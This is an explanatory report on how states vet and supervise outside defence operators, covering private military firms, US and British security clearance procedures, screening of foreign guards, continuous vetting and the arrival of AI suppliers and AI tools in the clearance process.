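# Vetting and supervising outside operators hired for state defence work, from private contractors to AI agents

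## Who are the outside operators, and why do states hire them?

An outside operator is a company, person or AI agent that does defence or security work for a state without belonging to its armed forces or civil service. States have used such operators since antiquity, when, for example, a Persian prince paid Xenophon's ten thousand Greek infantry to fight for him. *Outsourcing War* (Singer, 2005) dates the modern industry to the start of the 1990s, when armies shrank after the Cold War, Western governments grew reluctant to send their own troops into messy foreign conflicts, and privatising all kinds of public services was in fashion. A private military and security company (PMSC) sells armed guarding, training, intelligence or other military services. Outside operators also include caterers, network engineers and AI developers.

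### The main kinds and their numbers

Armed guards are the best-known outside operators. In occupied Iraq, a team from the American firm Blackwater protected Paul Bremer, the head of the Coalition Provisional Authority, with its own armed helicopter support. Blackwater is now part of Constellis, which had revenue of $1.4 billion in 2024 and employs more than 12,700 people, according to The Economist's *Private military companies eye boom as demand surges*. But armed guards are a small share of outside operators. In October 2020, the Department of Defense (2020) counted 22,562 contractors on its contracts in Afghanistan. Of these, 4,164 worked in security and 1,813, about 8% of the total, were armed private guards.

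Another 1,228 were interpreters. Interrogators are fewer and more notorious. At Abu Ghraib, the prison near Baghdad where American personnel abused Iraqi detainees, the firms CACI and Titan supplied interrogators and translators, respectively. Singer cites reports that all the translators and up to half the interrogators involved in the case were contractors.

Logistics firms feed, house and supply troops and repair their equipment. Kellogg, Brown & Root, then a division of Halliburton, held a contract in Iraq that observers in 2005 thought might be worth $13 billion. The US Army still buys this kind of support through its Logistics Civil Augmentation Program. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) examined $293.4 million in interim bills under that program. In Afghanistan in 2020, 7,543 contractors, a third of the total, worked in logistics and maintenance.

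Engineers and IT staff often need a security clearance, an official decision that a person may access classified information. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, contractors helped operate the Army's Patriot missile batteries and the Navy's Aegis missile-defence system. Most contracted engineers and IT staff work far from any front, so the 698 IT and communications contractors in Afghanistan in 2020 are a poor measure of their total number.

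AI suppliers are the newest kind of outside operator. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each won a Department of Defense contract in the summer of 2025. These companies primarily sell AI models, which are trained systems that can run as many identical copies. An AI agent is a model that someone has given tools, access and a task, and that takes a series of actions with little human direction. For example, a model acts as an agent when an office connects it to a classified network, tells it to find and repair faulty software, and leaves it to work through the night, but not when it summarises a report at an analyst's request. The supplier may have built the model while the department or another contractor chose the tools and access.

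The best figures on the overall scale are American. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) puts the Department of Defense's contract obligations for the 2024 fiscal year at $445 billion, against $310 billion for all other federal agencies combined. Services made up 54% of the department's total and goods the rest. Five companies (Lockheed Martin, RTX, Boeing, Northrop Grumman and General Dynamics) received 30% of the money. The department also reported about 400,620 full-time equivalents of contract labour that year, which is a measure of hours worked rather than a headcount. The count covers purchases of services above $3 million in four categories and leaves out some components whose figures may be secret, such as the Defense Intelligence Agency.

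Contractors often made up half or more of the Department of Defense's presence in Iraq and Afghanistan between 2001 and 2020. The census for US Central Command, whose area includes both countries and Syria, showed about 20,356 contractors in early 2025. The department's *Contractor Support of U.S. Operations in the USCENTCOM Area of Responsibility* (2021) gave almost the same number, 20,417, for the quarter in which American forces left Afghanistan. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider requiring similar reports for Latin America, Africa and Europe, so even the American record has large gaps.

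### Why states hire them

The least controversial reason for hiring outside operators is scarce skill. During a war, an army may need many speakers of a particular language, or technicians who know one weapon, and it may never need them again. Hiring is also faster, because a firm can recruit for a surge in demand while an army would have to enlist and train people.

Smaller militaries go further than the American one in buying whole capabilities. War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, describes how Canada outsourced basic pilot training, including the aircraft, and hired teams of explosive-detection dogs for its forces in Afghanistan. Britain planned to replace military search-and-rescue helicopters with a private service of 22 aircraft. A drone manufacturer in Israel says it has flown surveillance for the country's armed forces since 2002. These countries can take such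 risks partly because they can fall back on the United States, which has no ally of its own size.

Whether contractors are cheaper than soldiers is more contested. Tim Spicer, who founded the British firms Aegis and Sandline, told The Economist that his colleagues once calculated an American contractor to be about seven times cheaper than a regular soldier, and a British one ten times cheaper. Spicer sold the service, and the magazine does not show the calculation. Contractors could plausibly be cheaper because the state does not train them or pay their pensions. But Singer reported that contractors earned two to ten times military pay, with former special forces soldiers in Iraq making up to $1,000 a day. He added that their employers charged the government even more, for skills the military had paid to teach. Whether the state saves money depends on how long it needs the person and how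 many firms compete for the work. War Room adds that costs rise when nobody can foresee the conditions of the job or easily verify its quality, and both problems are common in war.

Contractors also help governments stay under limits on troop numbers. *Contractors*, by the Federation of American Scientists, quotes a March 2019 Pentagon manual that lists "mission-specific force cap restrictions" among the reasons why most operations will use contractors. The manual names a smaller military footprint and better "domestic US political support or buy-in" as possible benefits. Singer cites Colombia, where the Bush administration used firms to get round congressional limits on American involvement in the civil war. Russia has also used contractors to get round limits on troop numbers, on a larger scale. Ulrich Petersohn, a political scientist at the University of Liverpool, told The Economist that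 more than 50,000 commercial operators were at one time in Ukraine, mostly low-skilled and on the Russian side. He said they were used largely so that the government could avoid a formal draft.

Hiring a company also gives a government deniability. It can disown a company in a way it cannot disown a regiment, as Russia for years disowned the Wagner Group. Democracies gain a milder form of this advantage. In 2005, no public list recorded the contractors killed or kidnapped in the Iraq war, and the public could not obtain the firms' contracts under the Freedom of Information Act. These political reasons are a concern for oversight, because a government that hires a firm to avoid scrutiny has little reason to scrutinise the firm.

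### Machiavelli's objection

The classic case against hired soldiers is in the twelfth chapter of Niccolò Machiavelli's *The Prince*, written around 1513, when Italian states had relied on mercenary captains for generations. He calls such troops "useless and dangerous" and argues that their small wage is not enough to make them willing to die for their employer, so they are content to be soldiers only until a war begins. He adds that an incompetent captain will lose the war, while a capable one will pursue his own greatness, at his employer's expense if necessary. Francesco Sforza, for example, beat the Venetians for Milan and then joined them against the Milanese.

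Machiavelli notes that the loyalty of John Hawkwood, an English captain in Florentine service, "cannot be proved", because Hawkwood never won the victory that would have let him turn on Florence. Good behaviour by someone who has had no opportunity to betray is weak evidence of loyalty. Machiavelli also says that hired captains arranged war for their own comfort. They did not attack towns at night or campaign in winter, and they released prisoners without ransom. Their employers were paying for wars that the captains had little wish to finish. He wanted states to arm their own citizens and bind their commanders by law.

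The modern record only partly supports him. During periods of intense violence in Iraq, several firms delayed, suspended or ended their work, which put a heavy strain on American troops. Singer also reports that at other times contractors faced greater dangers than soldiers did; by early 2005 an estimated 175 contractors had died in Iraq. On the charge that mercenaries are "dangerous", Petersohn found that their presence between 1980 and 2016 was associated with a 39% lower rate of violence against civilians. This correlation does not fit the view that the trade is uniformly lawless, though it may arise simply because firms avoid the worst wars.

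Cordelli (2023), in *The wrong of mercenarism*, restates the objection to mercenaries without relying on their character. She argues that a soldier's promise gives the state authority to order him to stay when death is almost certain, and that a private person cannot sign away that authority in an ordinary contract, any more than he can sign himself into slavery. A contract that claims to transfer it does not bind the mercenary, and if he merely waives his right to leave, the state should generally refuse the offer. Cécile Fabre argues instead that because an arms maker may sell guns for a just defensive war, a person may sell fighting services for one. Cordelli replies that the arms maker hands over an object, while the fighter hands over the decision whether he lives. Her argument covers ground combat and perhaps essential support in dangerous places, but not drone operators, who run little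 risk of death. By the same reasoning, it would not cover an AI agent.

### The principal-agent problem

Economists have a general account of the problem Machiavelli saw in the Italian captains. A principal delegates a task to an agent, who may know more and want something different. (This older sense of "agent" has no connection with AI agents.) Here the state is the principal and the outside operator is the agent. The state wants a secure embassy or a reliable network, and the firm wants a profit. This difference matters mainly because the state cannot see everything the firm does.

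Before signing a contract, a firm knows more than the state about its own quality. If one firm trains its guards properly and another does not, but the two look alike on paper, the careless firm can bid less because its costs are lower. The state therefore tends to end up with the worse supplier, a problem known as adverse selection. Firms face the same problem with individuals when they rush to fill posts. US Army investigators found that about 35% of CACI's interrogators at Abu Ghraib had no formal military training in interrogation, and other inquiries found that firms in Iraq had hired a former British soldier who had been imprisoned for working with Irish terrorists.

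Once the contract is signed, the state cannot fully see what the operator does, a problem known as moral hazard. It includes cheating, such as billing for work not done, one of the accusations against Halliburton in a dispute over charges that had reached $1.8 billion by 2005. It also includes conduct that fully complies with the contract. A security firm, for example, is paid to keep its client alive. War Room points out that such a firm may be less careful than soldiers would be about how it affects local people, although the whole campaign may depend on their goodwill.

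No contract can cover everything that happens in a war. When conditions change, staff may refuse work outside their job description, and a firm that has become the only supplier can demand a higher price, which economists call the hold-up problem. Machiavelli records an extreme case in which the Venetians came to distrust their captain Carmagnola, did not dare to let him go, and had him killed.

Several political scientists have applied this reasoning to armed force. Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) treats a country's own military as the agent of its civilian leaders and examines when it will do as they wish or shirk. Deborah Avant's *The Market for Force* (2005) examines how buying force from companies affects a state's control over violence. Singer stresses that contractors stand outside the chain of command and can walk off the job. Hiring an AI supplier creates the same two gaps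 in knowledge. The supplier knows far more than its customer about how it trained and tested a model, and an AI agent can take more actions in an hour than an official can read through in a day.

### Inherently governmental functions

States can avoid the problem by not delegating. US law reserves "inherently governmental functions" for government employees. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines these as functions "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform them. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy's *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011) turned this phrase into two tests, and contractors may not perform a function that meets either one.

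The nature test is whether the work exercises the sovereign powers of the United States, as arresting or sentencing a person does. The discretion test is whether the contractor's choices would commit the government to a course of action. A contractor may develop options, or carry out a decision, if existing rules set the range of acceptable conduct and an official can override what the contractor does. But if the contractor's draft is so close to final that the official can only approve it, the contractor has in effect made the decision. The same problem arises when an AI model ranks a thousand intelligence reports and an officer has time to read only ten.

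The letter lists all combat as inherently governmental, along with some security work connected with combat, and treats building security as ordinary contract work. It leaves the large area between them to case-by-case judgement. Guarding an embassy gate is routine in a quiet capital, but in a city under attack the guard may have to decide whether to fire into a crowd. Under the letter, security in a volatile place may be inherently governmental if the responsible official cannot foresee what will happen and so cannot specify acceptable conduct in advance.

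In public comments on the draft policy, about 30,000 respondents used a form letter to ask the government to reserve all security and intelligence work for its own employees, while about 240 used another to warn that the policy would discourage useful contracting. Some respondents proposed a "principal-agent" test, which would have reserved any function where poor control over outsiders could create serious risks. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy rejected the test, saying it would identify much the same functions as the policy already did and cause confusion. However, the office's passage on volatile places comes close to applying that test.

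Older disputes concern the term “inherently governmental” itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance* identifies two main definitions in federal law and policy, and reports concern that their overlap may have let contractors do work that belongs to officials. War Room says that "we get to decide what inherently governmental means". The part of the federal procurement rules that covers these decisions is also changing. Schwabe's *FAR Council Issues Revisions to Parts 7, 24, and 44*, a law firm's summary, describes an August 2025 version that favours flexible planning over checklists. According to George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), agencies were applying the wider rewrite through temporary deviations while formal rulemaking continued.

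### Four means of control

A state has four ways to control the work it hands over. It can select a company on its record, ownership and price, and vet the people or systems that will receive access. Both are meant to reduce adverse selection. It can also monitor the work and punish misconduct with lost fees, exclusion from future contracts or prison. Monitoring and sanctions address moral hazard.

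Monitoring and penalties depend on each other. Let g be what an operator gains by breaking a rule, p the chance that the state finds out and acts, and s the cost of the penalty to the operator. An operator who cares only about money will break the rule whenever g is greater than p × s. If a firm can save $1 million by skipping training, and the chance of a penalty is one in ten, the penalty has to exceed $10 million to deter it. If no one is watching, p is zero and no penalty is large enough to deter the firm.

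## How are people and companies checked before they are given access?

People cannot apply for a US security clearance for themselves. Ruth Keller, an invented network engineer, first needs a job offer from a company that does classified work, and that company has to sponsor her. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Department of Defense, would probably handle her case. According to DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025), the agency is responsible for 85% of the federal government's national security clearance decisions. In *Personnel Vetting*, Czyz (2026) told Congress on behalf of its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), that DCSA conducts around 2 million background investigations a year.

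### From questionnaire to decision

Keller starts by filling in a long questionnaire about her past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. The government has used the same three forms for more than 30 years and is now replacing them with a single one. The change has barely begun. DCSA collected just over 300 of the new forms between April and June 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials in charge of vetting reform.

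An investigator compares Keller's answers with criminal, credit and employment records. Because Keller's job requires a Top Secret clearance, the investigator also interviews her and people who know her. The investigator only collects the facts, and a second official, the adjudicator, evaluates them.

Many people start work before the final decision. Agencies can make a preliminary determination from partial information, such as a clean form, fingerprints and a few checks that tend to reveal problems. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80% of workers undergoing vetting do not have to wait for the final decision. The estimate covers all kinds of federal vetting, including for jobs that involve no secrets, and only about half of agencies had supplied data.

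The adjudicator works from the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), also known as Security Executive Agent Directive 4. (The Security Executive Agent is the Director of National Intelligence, acting as head of clearance policy.) The same 13 guidelines apply to civil servants, soldiers and contractors:

- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference
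- sexual behaviour, personal conduct and financial considerations
- alcohol consumption, drug involvement and psychological conditions
- criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology

Each guideline explains the concern, then lists conditions that may disqualify a person and conditions that may mitigate it. Under the "whole-person concept", the adjudicator considers how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the person was, why they did it, whether they have changed, and whether someone could use it to put pressure on them. The guidelines contain no points or weights, and the result is supposed to be an "overall common sense judgment", so two careful adjudicators could reach different decisions on the same file.

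The adjudicator may grant access only if it is "clearly consistent" with the interests of the United States, and must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. Under this rule, the government will turn away some trustworthy people in order to admit fewer dangerous ones. The Security Executive Agent also concedes that "there is no positive test for allegiance", only negative signs. Machiavelli likewise could not prove the loyalty of the mercenary John Hawkwood.

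### How debts and foreign relatives are weighed

Suppose Keller lost her job when her employer closed, was out of work for nine months and fell $42,000 behind on her credit cards. She told her creditors, agreed a repayment plan and has made 14 monthly payments. She also phones her brother every week, and he runs a bakery in a country whose intelligence services are known to target Americans.

The debts raise a concern under the financial guideline, which covers both an inability to pay and a history of not paying. The Security Executive Agent reasons that a financially overextended person is at greater risk of doing something illegal for money, and that debt may also be a sign of gambling, drinking or poor self-control. But under the guideline, it counts in a person's favour if the cause was largely beyond their control and they acted responsibly. Keller meets the first condition because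 she lost her job, and the second because she contacted her creditors and kept to the plan. Her redundancy would help her much less if she had ignored their letters until an investigator asked about them, and not at all if she had lost the money at a casino.

Her brother raises a concern under the foreign influence guideline if contact with him creates a "heightened risk" of pressure or exploitation. The country matters because its intelligence services might threaten him to put pressure on her. They speak every week, so Keller can't argue that their contact is casual and infrequent. She could instead argue that her brother, a baker with no government ties, is unlikely to force her to choose between him and the United States. She could also point to deep and long-standing ties at home, such as a house, a husband and children at American schools.

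The adjudicator then has to consider both problems together, because each makes the other somewhat worse. A foreign intelligence service that knew about the debts could offer to pay them. The repayment plan reduces that risk. A reasonable adjudicator could approve Keller, perhaps with a warning that she may lose the clearance if she takes on new debts. If the concerns were serious enough to justify refusal but the agency could manage the specific risk, the adjudicator could recommend approval with a formal exception.

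Lying about the debts would probably hurt Keller more than the debts themselves. Deliberately leaving them off the questionnaire is a separate concern under the personal conduct guideline, and applicants who refuse to give investigators truthful answers are normally denied clearance. Keller could still repair the damage if she corrected the form promptly and in good faith before anyone confronted her with the facts. The guidelines treat a concealed debt much more harshly than an admitted one because the process depends on applicants supplying information about themselves.

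### Refusal and appeal

If the government intends to refuse Keller access, it has to give her a written statement of reasons. The Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992) sets out the procedure for contractor staff. Keller answers each allegation and can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, where she may bring a lawyer, call witnesses and question those who testify against her. The government has to prove any facts she disputes. She has to persuade the judge that she should have access despite the facts she admits or the government proves. The losing side can appeal to a board, which does not accept new evidence.

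The ordinary courts offer little help to someone challenging a clearance decision. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that no one has a right to a clearance and that judges should generally leave the merits of these decisions to the executive. The 2017 guidelines also create no right enforceable against the government.

### Clearing the company

Keller's employer needs its own approval, called a facility clearance. The rules are in the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (32 CFR Part 117), and National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101* explains the steps. A government office or a cleared contractor sponsors the company and shows that the company needs classified information for a specific contract. Once DCSA accepts the sponsorship, the company has 20 days to submit a package that includes its governing documents, a chart of who owns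 and controls it, a security agreement with the government, a certificate about foreign interests and a list of its key managers.

The key managers include the most senior official and the facility security officer, who runs the company's security programme. They need personal clearances at the same level as the facility. DCSA also examines parent companies, private equity backers and every other tier of the corporate structure, since an owner may be able to overrule trustworthy managers.

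That last problem is known as foreign ownership, control or influence. A company is considered to be under it if a foreign interest has the power, whether or not it has ever used it, to direct the company's affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. DCSA considers the size and source of the stake, the foreign country's record of espionage against American targets, whether a foreign government is behind the investment, and how sensitive the work is. The certificate also asks about foreign directors, debts and income, because a lender or a dominant customer can have influence without owning shares.

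The remedies become stricter as foreign control increases. If a foreign investment fund holds a small stake in an AI start-up and cannot appoint a director, a board resolution that acknowledges the stake and shuts the fund out of classified matters may be enough. If the fund can appoint a director but does not control the company, DCSA can require a security control agreement, which adds cleared American directors and supervision of contacts with the fund.

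If the fund buys a majority, there are two main options. Under a special security agreement, the fund keeps representation on the board, but the company may need a separate finding that giving it the most sensitive information serves the national interest. BAE Systems, Inc., the American arm of the British arms manufacturer, operates under such an agreement. Under a proxy agreement or voting trust, the fund transfers its voting rights to cleared American citizens and keeps little more than the financial benefits of ownership, and the company usually faces no extra limits on access.

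Officials now want to make these checks much faster. In its two-year plan, DCSA (2026) aims to finish facility clearance and foreign ownership reviews within 14 days of receiving a package in 90% of cases, and within 30 days in the rest. It also wants companies to put any required remedies in place within 45 days on average. These targets are for a computer system that DCSA does not expect to have fully running until the end of fiscal year 2027.

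The sponsorship rule has favoured established contractors. A new company may need classified information to show that its product is useful, but it cannot get that information until someone has a classified contract for it. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, opened a 36-month pilot to address this problem. Mondaq's *New DIU Program Creates Pathway For Nontraditional Contractors To Obtain Facility Clearances* (2026) reports that selected companies can be sponsored for a Top Secret facility clearance before they have a specific classified contract. The first round is for companies working on defences against unmanned systems at sea.

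A facility clearance protects the government's secrets, which are only part of what matters at an AI supplier. An engineer who trains a model on commercial data may never see a classified document and so need no clearance, even if the Department of Defense later uses that model. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, lists vetting adapted to people with access to sensitive AI capabilities among the areas that need work. The experts did not rank it among their top ten priorities.

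### Armed contractors in war zones

Permission to carry a weapon is separate from a clearance. For private security contractors working for the US government in war zones, 32 CFR Part 159 sets the rules. A company that wants to arm its guards must explain where they will work, what threat they face and whom or what they will protect. It must document that each guard has qualified on their weapon and been trained in the law of armed conflict and the rules for the use of force. It must also check that US law does not bar the guard from possessing a firearm, for example because of a conviction for domestic violence. The guard and the company acknowledge in writing that they may face prosecution for misusing force.

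A military lawyer reviews the request, and the regional combatant commander or a designated general or admiral approves or refuses it. The company also registers its guards and accounts for their weapons and vehicles, so that commanders know who is armed in their area. The Department of Defense has used a central database, the Synchronized Predeployment and Operational Tracker, to record contractors in war zones.

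Guards from the host country or a third country are harder to check. US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan collected fingerprints, iris scans and photographs from many such workers before letting them onto bases, then compared the data with records of suspects, former detainees and people linked to past attacks. Although a match is strong evidence, the lack of one shows only that the person is not in the database.

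GAO's *Contingency Contract Management* (2009) describes a dispute within the Department of Defense over a presidential directive on background screening. Intelligence officials read the directive as requiring a government check of foreign guards equivalent to the one for American contractors. Acquisition officials replied that this was not feasible, because criminal and employment records vary widely between countries, and that it would severely limit the number of foreigners the department could hire. The State Department had already developed procedures for screening its foreign guards in Iraq.

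The Department of Defense never adopted the department-wide procedures that GAO recommended. In May 2012 it instead began requiring security contractors to follow an industry standard that covers staff selection and training. This moved much of the responsibility for checking foreign guards to the companies that profit from hiring them.

### British vetting

Britain also bases the depth of its checks on the access a job requires. It has four main levels, and the first is a pre-employment check rather than a formal clearance.

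| Level | Typical access | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard | Routine government work | Identity, right to work, recent employment, unspent convictions |
| Counter-Terrorist Check | Sites, information or public figures that terrorists might target | Adds a questionnaire and checks of criminal and Security Service (MI5) records |
| Security Check | Regular, unsupervised access to Secret material | Adds a check of credit and financial history |
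| Developed Vetting | Regular, unsupervised access to Top Secret material | Adds a detailed interview, a fuller review of finances, and enquiries with referees |

In Britain, employers carry out the baseline check themselves, while United Kingdom Security Vetting, a government body, handles the higher levels. The top two, Security Check and Developed Vetting, correspond roughly to American Secret and Top Secret clearances. As in the United States, a contractor needs a sponsor, and vetting officers consider debts and foreign ties in the context of the person's whole life. Britain also normally expects applicants to have lived in the country for several years, up to ten for Developed Vetting, because officials cannot easily check time spent abroad.

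Appeal rights differ more. Contractor staff who lose a British clearance can appeal to the independent Security Vetting Appeals Panel after exhausting internal appeals, but people refused at recruitment cannot. An American contractor in Keller's position can have a hearing even if she has never held a clearance.

### Continuous vetting

Until recently, American officials reinvestigated clearance holders every five or ten years, depending on the clearance level. Serious debt or an arrest soon after a review could go unnoticed for years. Under continuous vetting, computers check criminal, financial and other records for as long as a person holds a clearance, and send an alert when something new appears. A security official then decides whether the alert concerns the right person, whether it matters and whether to investigate.

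The change is part of Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform of federal vetting that began in 2018. At the end of June 2026, DCSA stopped offering the old reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. Contractor staff in continuous vetting must now submit an updated questionnaire every five years, whatever their clearance level, according to *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Smith, 2026). The questionnaire is still useful because it can reveal things that records miss, such as a new foreign partner.

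By June 2026, 78% of the people the reform is meant to cover were in continuous vetting, up from 74% at the end of 2025. But the Performance Accountability Council lowered its rating of this part of the reform from "Fair" to "Poor", citing delays to improvements in the system. Those not yet enrolled are mostly in jobs without access to secrets, since agencies had already enrolled people in national security posts. The council had wanted everyone in the next group, non-sensitive "public trust" positions, enrolled by September 2025, but only 54% were enrolled by June 2026. It expects to enrol the full population by September 2028.

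There is some evidence that the checks find problems sooner. DCSA estimates that continuous vetting identifies problematic behaviour three years earlier in high-risk positions and seven years earlier in moderate-risk ones, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for the end of 2025. For every 100 people enrolled, it produces about 1.13 alerts a quarter that are new to officials and require action. A contractor with 1,000 enrolled staff could expect about 45 such alerts a year. These are the agency's own figures, and they do not measure whether finding problems such as debt earlier prevents leaks.

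The alerts also create a lot of work. Czyz reports that the number needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 by the spring of 2025. Between April and June 2026, alert cases requiring further investigation tripled from 9,000 to 27,000. The council's supplementary figures show DCSA's total backlog rising from 98,000 cases in January to more than 152,000, although its main report for the same quarter gives a backlog of 121,000. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that contractors have complained about how the agency handles alerts and want more data on it.

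Much of the delay comes from a computer system, National Background Investigation Services. The Department of Defense began building it in 2016, after hackers had stolen vetting files on more than 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. It was due in 2019, but the department missed several deadlines, paused development in early 2024, and now aims to finish by the end of fiscal 2027. By the end of fiscal 2024 it had spent $2.4 billion on building the new system and maintaining the old ones, and it expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. Czyz considers the new cost estimate reliable, but not the new schedule. The government has postponed completion of the wider reform from 2026 to 2028.

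New clearances have become faster but still miss their targets. In early 2025, the fastest 90% of initial Top Secret cases took an average of 206 days from start to finish, against a target of 114. A year later, the council reported an average of 148 days for the equivalent group of high-risk cases, against a new target of 75. Leaving out the slowest 10% lowers the average considerably. In spring 2026, the investigation stage alone averaged 67 days under the old method, which left those cases out, and 82 days when the council counted every case.

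All of these times deserve some caution because GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) identifies significant problems with the reliability of clearance data. The council itself reports that GAO found 86% of the agency timeliness data it reviewed was inaccurate, and about a third was off by more than 20%.

### AI in the clearance process

DCSA hopes AI will help it keep up with clearance requests. Mark Nehmer, an analytics chief at the agency, expects some 43,000 a year as the military buys more from commercial companies. In Defense One's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, he said AI could cut parts of the process from months to hours. He wants it to make "little tiny decisions" and then give a human analyst the evidence and a conclusion the analyst would also have reached. He did not name the AI systems.

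DCSA promises in its plan that "people will own every trust decision", but the value of that promise depends on how the analyst reviews the package. An analyst who reads the original records can catch an error, such as a debt that belongs to someone with the same name. An analyst who has five minutes for each case and sees only a summary will probably approve what the system suggests. There is a similar risk that officials will approve the near-final drafts contractors write for them without checking them properly.

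Some agencies already use a service called eVetting, which applies fixed rules to approve simple cases without manual review. Complicated cases like Keller's still go to an adjudicator. Agencies used eVetting for more than 102,000 favourable decisions in 2025, and the council estimates that this saved a total of 4.2 million days of waiting. Because the system only approves people, its errors would mostly be approvals of people whom a human would have questioned.

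AI lie detection is more contentious. Military Times' *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (2026) describes agency slides from 2021 to 2025 on AI models for detecting deception in spoken and written language. In July 2026 an unnamed Pentagon official defended such analysis as standardised and objective, and said the models were trained mainly on laboratory studies with volunteers. A volunteer told to lie in an experiment has much less at stake than an applicant whose career depends on the interview, so accuracy in the laboratory may not carry over to real vetting. Scientists, security lawyers and AI auditors warned that detecting deception from speech or faces lacks scientific support.

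DCSA has since told reporters that its current polygraph research uses no generative AI, large language models, facial analysis or voice analysis. It did not address the other models in the slides that scan language for deception. Budget documents still list $31 million for a polygraph project that includes AI scoring algorithms and thermal imaging. Under the 2017 guidelines, officials may not act against a person based on an examiner's technical reading of a polygraph unless they also have other significant information.

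## Why does screening miss people who later do harm?

Screening misses people for four main reasons. Records may not exist, or the checker may be unable to get them. The company doing the checks may earn more by working fast than by working well. One office may know something alarming and not tell another, or may act on it too late. And a person who deserved to pass may change afterwards. Screening is harder still because spies and killers are so rare that even a good test mostly flags innocent people.

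### Missing records

Private firms that check an American's criminal record have no complete file to search. GAO's *Rebuilding Iraq* (2006), testimony to Congress on security firms, lists the gaps. An official at one screening firm said that only 66 of Ohio's 88 counties reported crimes to the state's central repository. Illinois audited its computerised criminal histories in 2003 and found that only 59% were complete. Commercial databases may lack recent offences. Screeners also tend to search only the courts that hold most criminal cases, so they can miss a violent incident that went to a family court.

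According to estimates that GAO cited in 2009, the Defense and State Departments had more than 16,000 armed guards under contract in Iraq, most of them not American. About 77% came from third countries, 11% were Iraqis, and 12% came from the United States and coalition partners such as Britain and Australia.

Foreign applicants are much harder to check. India keeps criminal records locally, so a screener may find an offence only if the applicant admits to having lived where he committed it. Some countries keep records for just three to five years, and in others corruption makes them unreliable. Many have no national identity numbers, so the screener can't be sure that a court file is about the applicant. In some places, privacy laws allow a record to be released only to the applicant, who can then decide whether to share it.

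Iraq had few usable police records. One security company told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) that it relied on tribal leaders to screen its Iraqi staff. Another left screening to an Iraqi subcontractor that claimed to have a process for it. GAO concluded that it might be impossible to know the true identities and backgrounds of thousands of guards.

In March 2005, shortly after a bomb in a dining hall killed 14 American soldiers, the Department of Defense made fingerprint and iris scans compulsory for most non-American workers entering its bases in Iraq. But it had few foreign records to check them against. The FBI's fingerprint database covered more than 51 million people who had been arrested in the United States, but only about 50,000 of its records came from Interpol, the international police organisation. Interpol held only notices of wanted people, and kept them for five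 years. The scans did catch several applicants with American criminal records, but they could reveal little about a guard from Nepal who had never visited the United States.

The State Department faced the same gaps and did more to address them. As GAO described the process in 2009, a contracting officer's representative, the US official who monitors on site whether a contractor is meeting its contract, first reviewed each applicant's résumé. The firm then checked the applicant's work history, police record, military service and credit. After that, the department's security bureau investigated and made the decision. For foreigners, it searched the database that embassies use to decide on visas, and the security officer at the American embassy in the applicant's home country could interview the applicant. When officials in Uganda discovered applicants using false documents, they required the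 security officer to interview Ugandans in person before approving them.

The Department of Defense had no department-wide screening process, because its intelligence and acquisition officials could not agree on one. The military command in Iraq devised its own, and parts of it were unworkable. The command told contractors to use FBI and CIA records where possible, although private firms may have no access to them. One company asked applicants for a certificate of good conduct issued through Interpol, which only the applicant could obtain, so a dishonest applicant had a reason to forge it. GAO also read the screening plans of four companies that guarded American bases. One company promised to check every foreign applicant for a criminal record, but its plan did not explain which records it would search, how far back it would look, or what it would do if it found something.

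Even when a check found something, it was unclear whether any official would read the results. Officers at the command told GAO that the office approving weapons first reviewed each guard's screening results, but that office said it never saw them. The contracting officer's representatives checked that the right documents were in the file but were not trained to interpret them. A guard with a serious conviction could therefore receive a rifle unless his employer chose to reject him.

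The State Department's procedure was clearly better on paper. However, GAO did not compare how much harm each department's guards later did, so its findings are not evidence that the extra checks prevented any. The State Department also had only about 3,300 armed guards in Iraq, compared with the Department of Defense's 12,900, which must have made personal interviews easier to arrange.

### A checker paid by the case

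In 1996 the US government turned the investigations branch of its Office of Personnel Management into a private company, U.S. Investigations Services (USIS). The office stayed in overall charge of background checks but hired USIS and other firms to carry them out. By 2014 contractors performed 70% of the investigations, and USIS performed almost half of those, according to *Contracting Out Security Clearance Investigations* (2014), a report by the House Oversight Committee's Democratic staff.

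The government was the first to press for faster investigations. In 1999 its auditors examined 530 Department of Defense investigations and found that half had taken 204 days or more. The vast majority also failed to meet federal standards, but the delays drew the stronger response, and Congress set tighter deadlines in 2004.

According to the Justice Department's *United States' Complaint* (2014), USIS earned between $95 and $2,500 per case, depending on the type. It received about 90% of this when it delivered the file and the rest when the case closed. Before delivery, a USIS reviewer had to read every investigator's report, send back any that fell short, and mark the others "Review Complete". The review took staff time but brought in no extra fee, and sending back a report delayed payment for the whole case.

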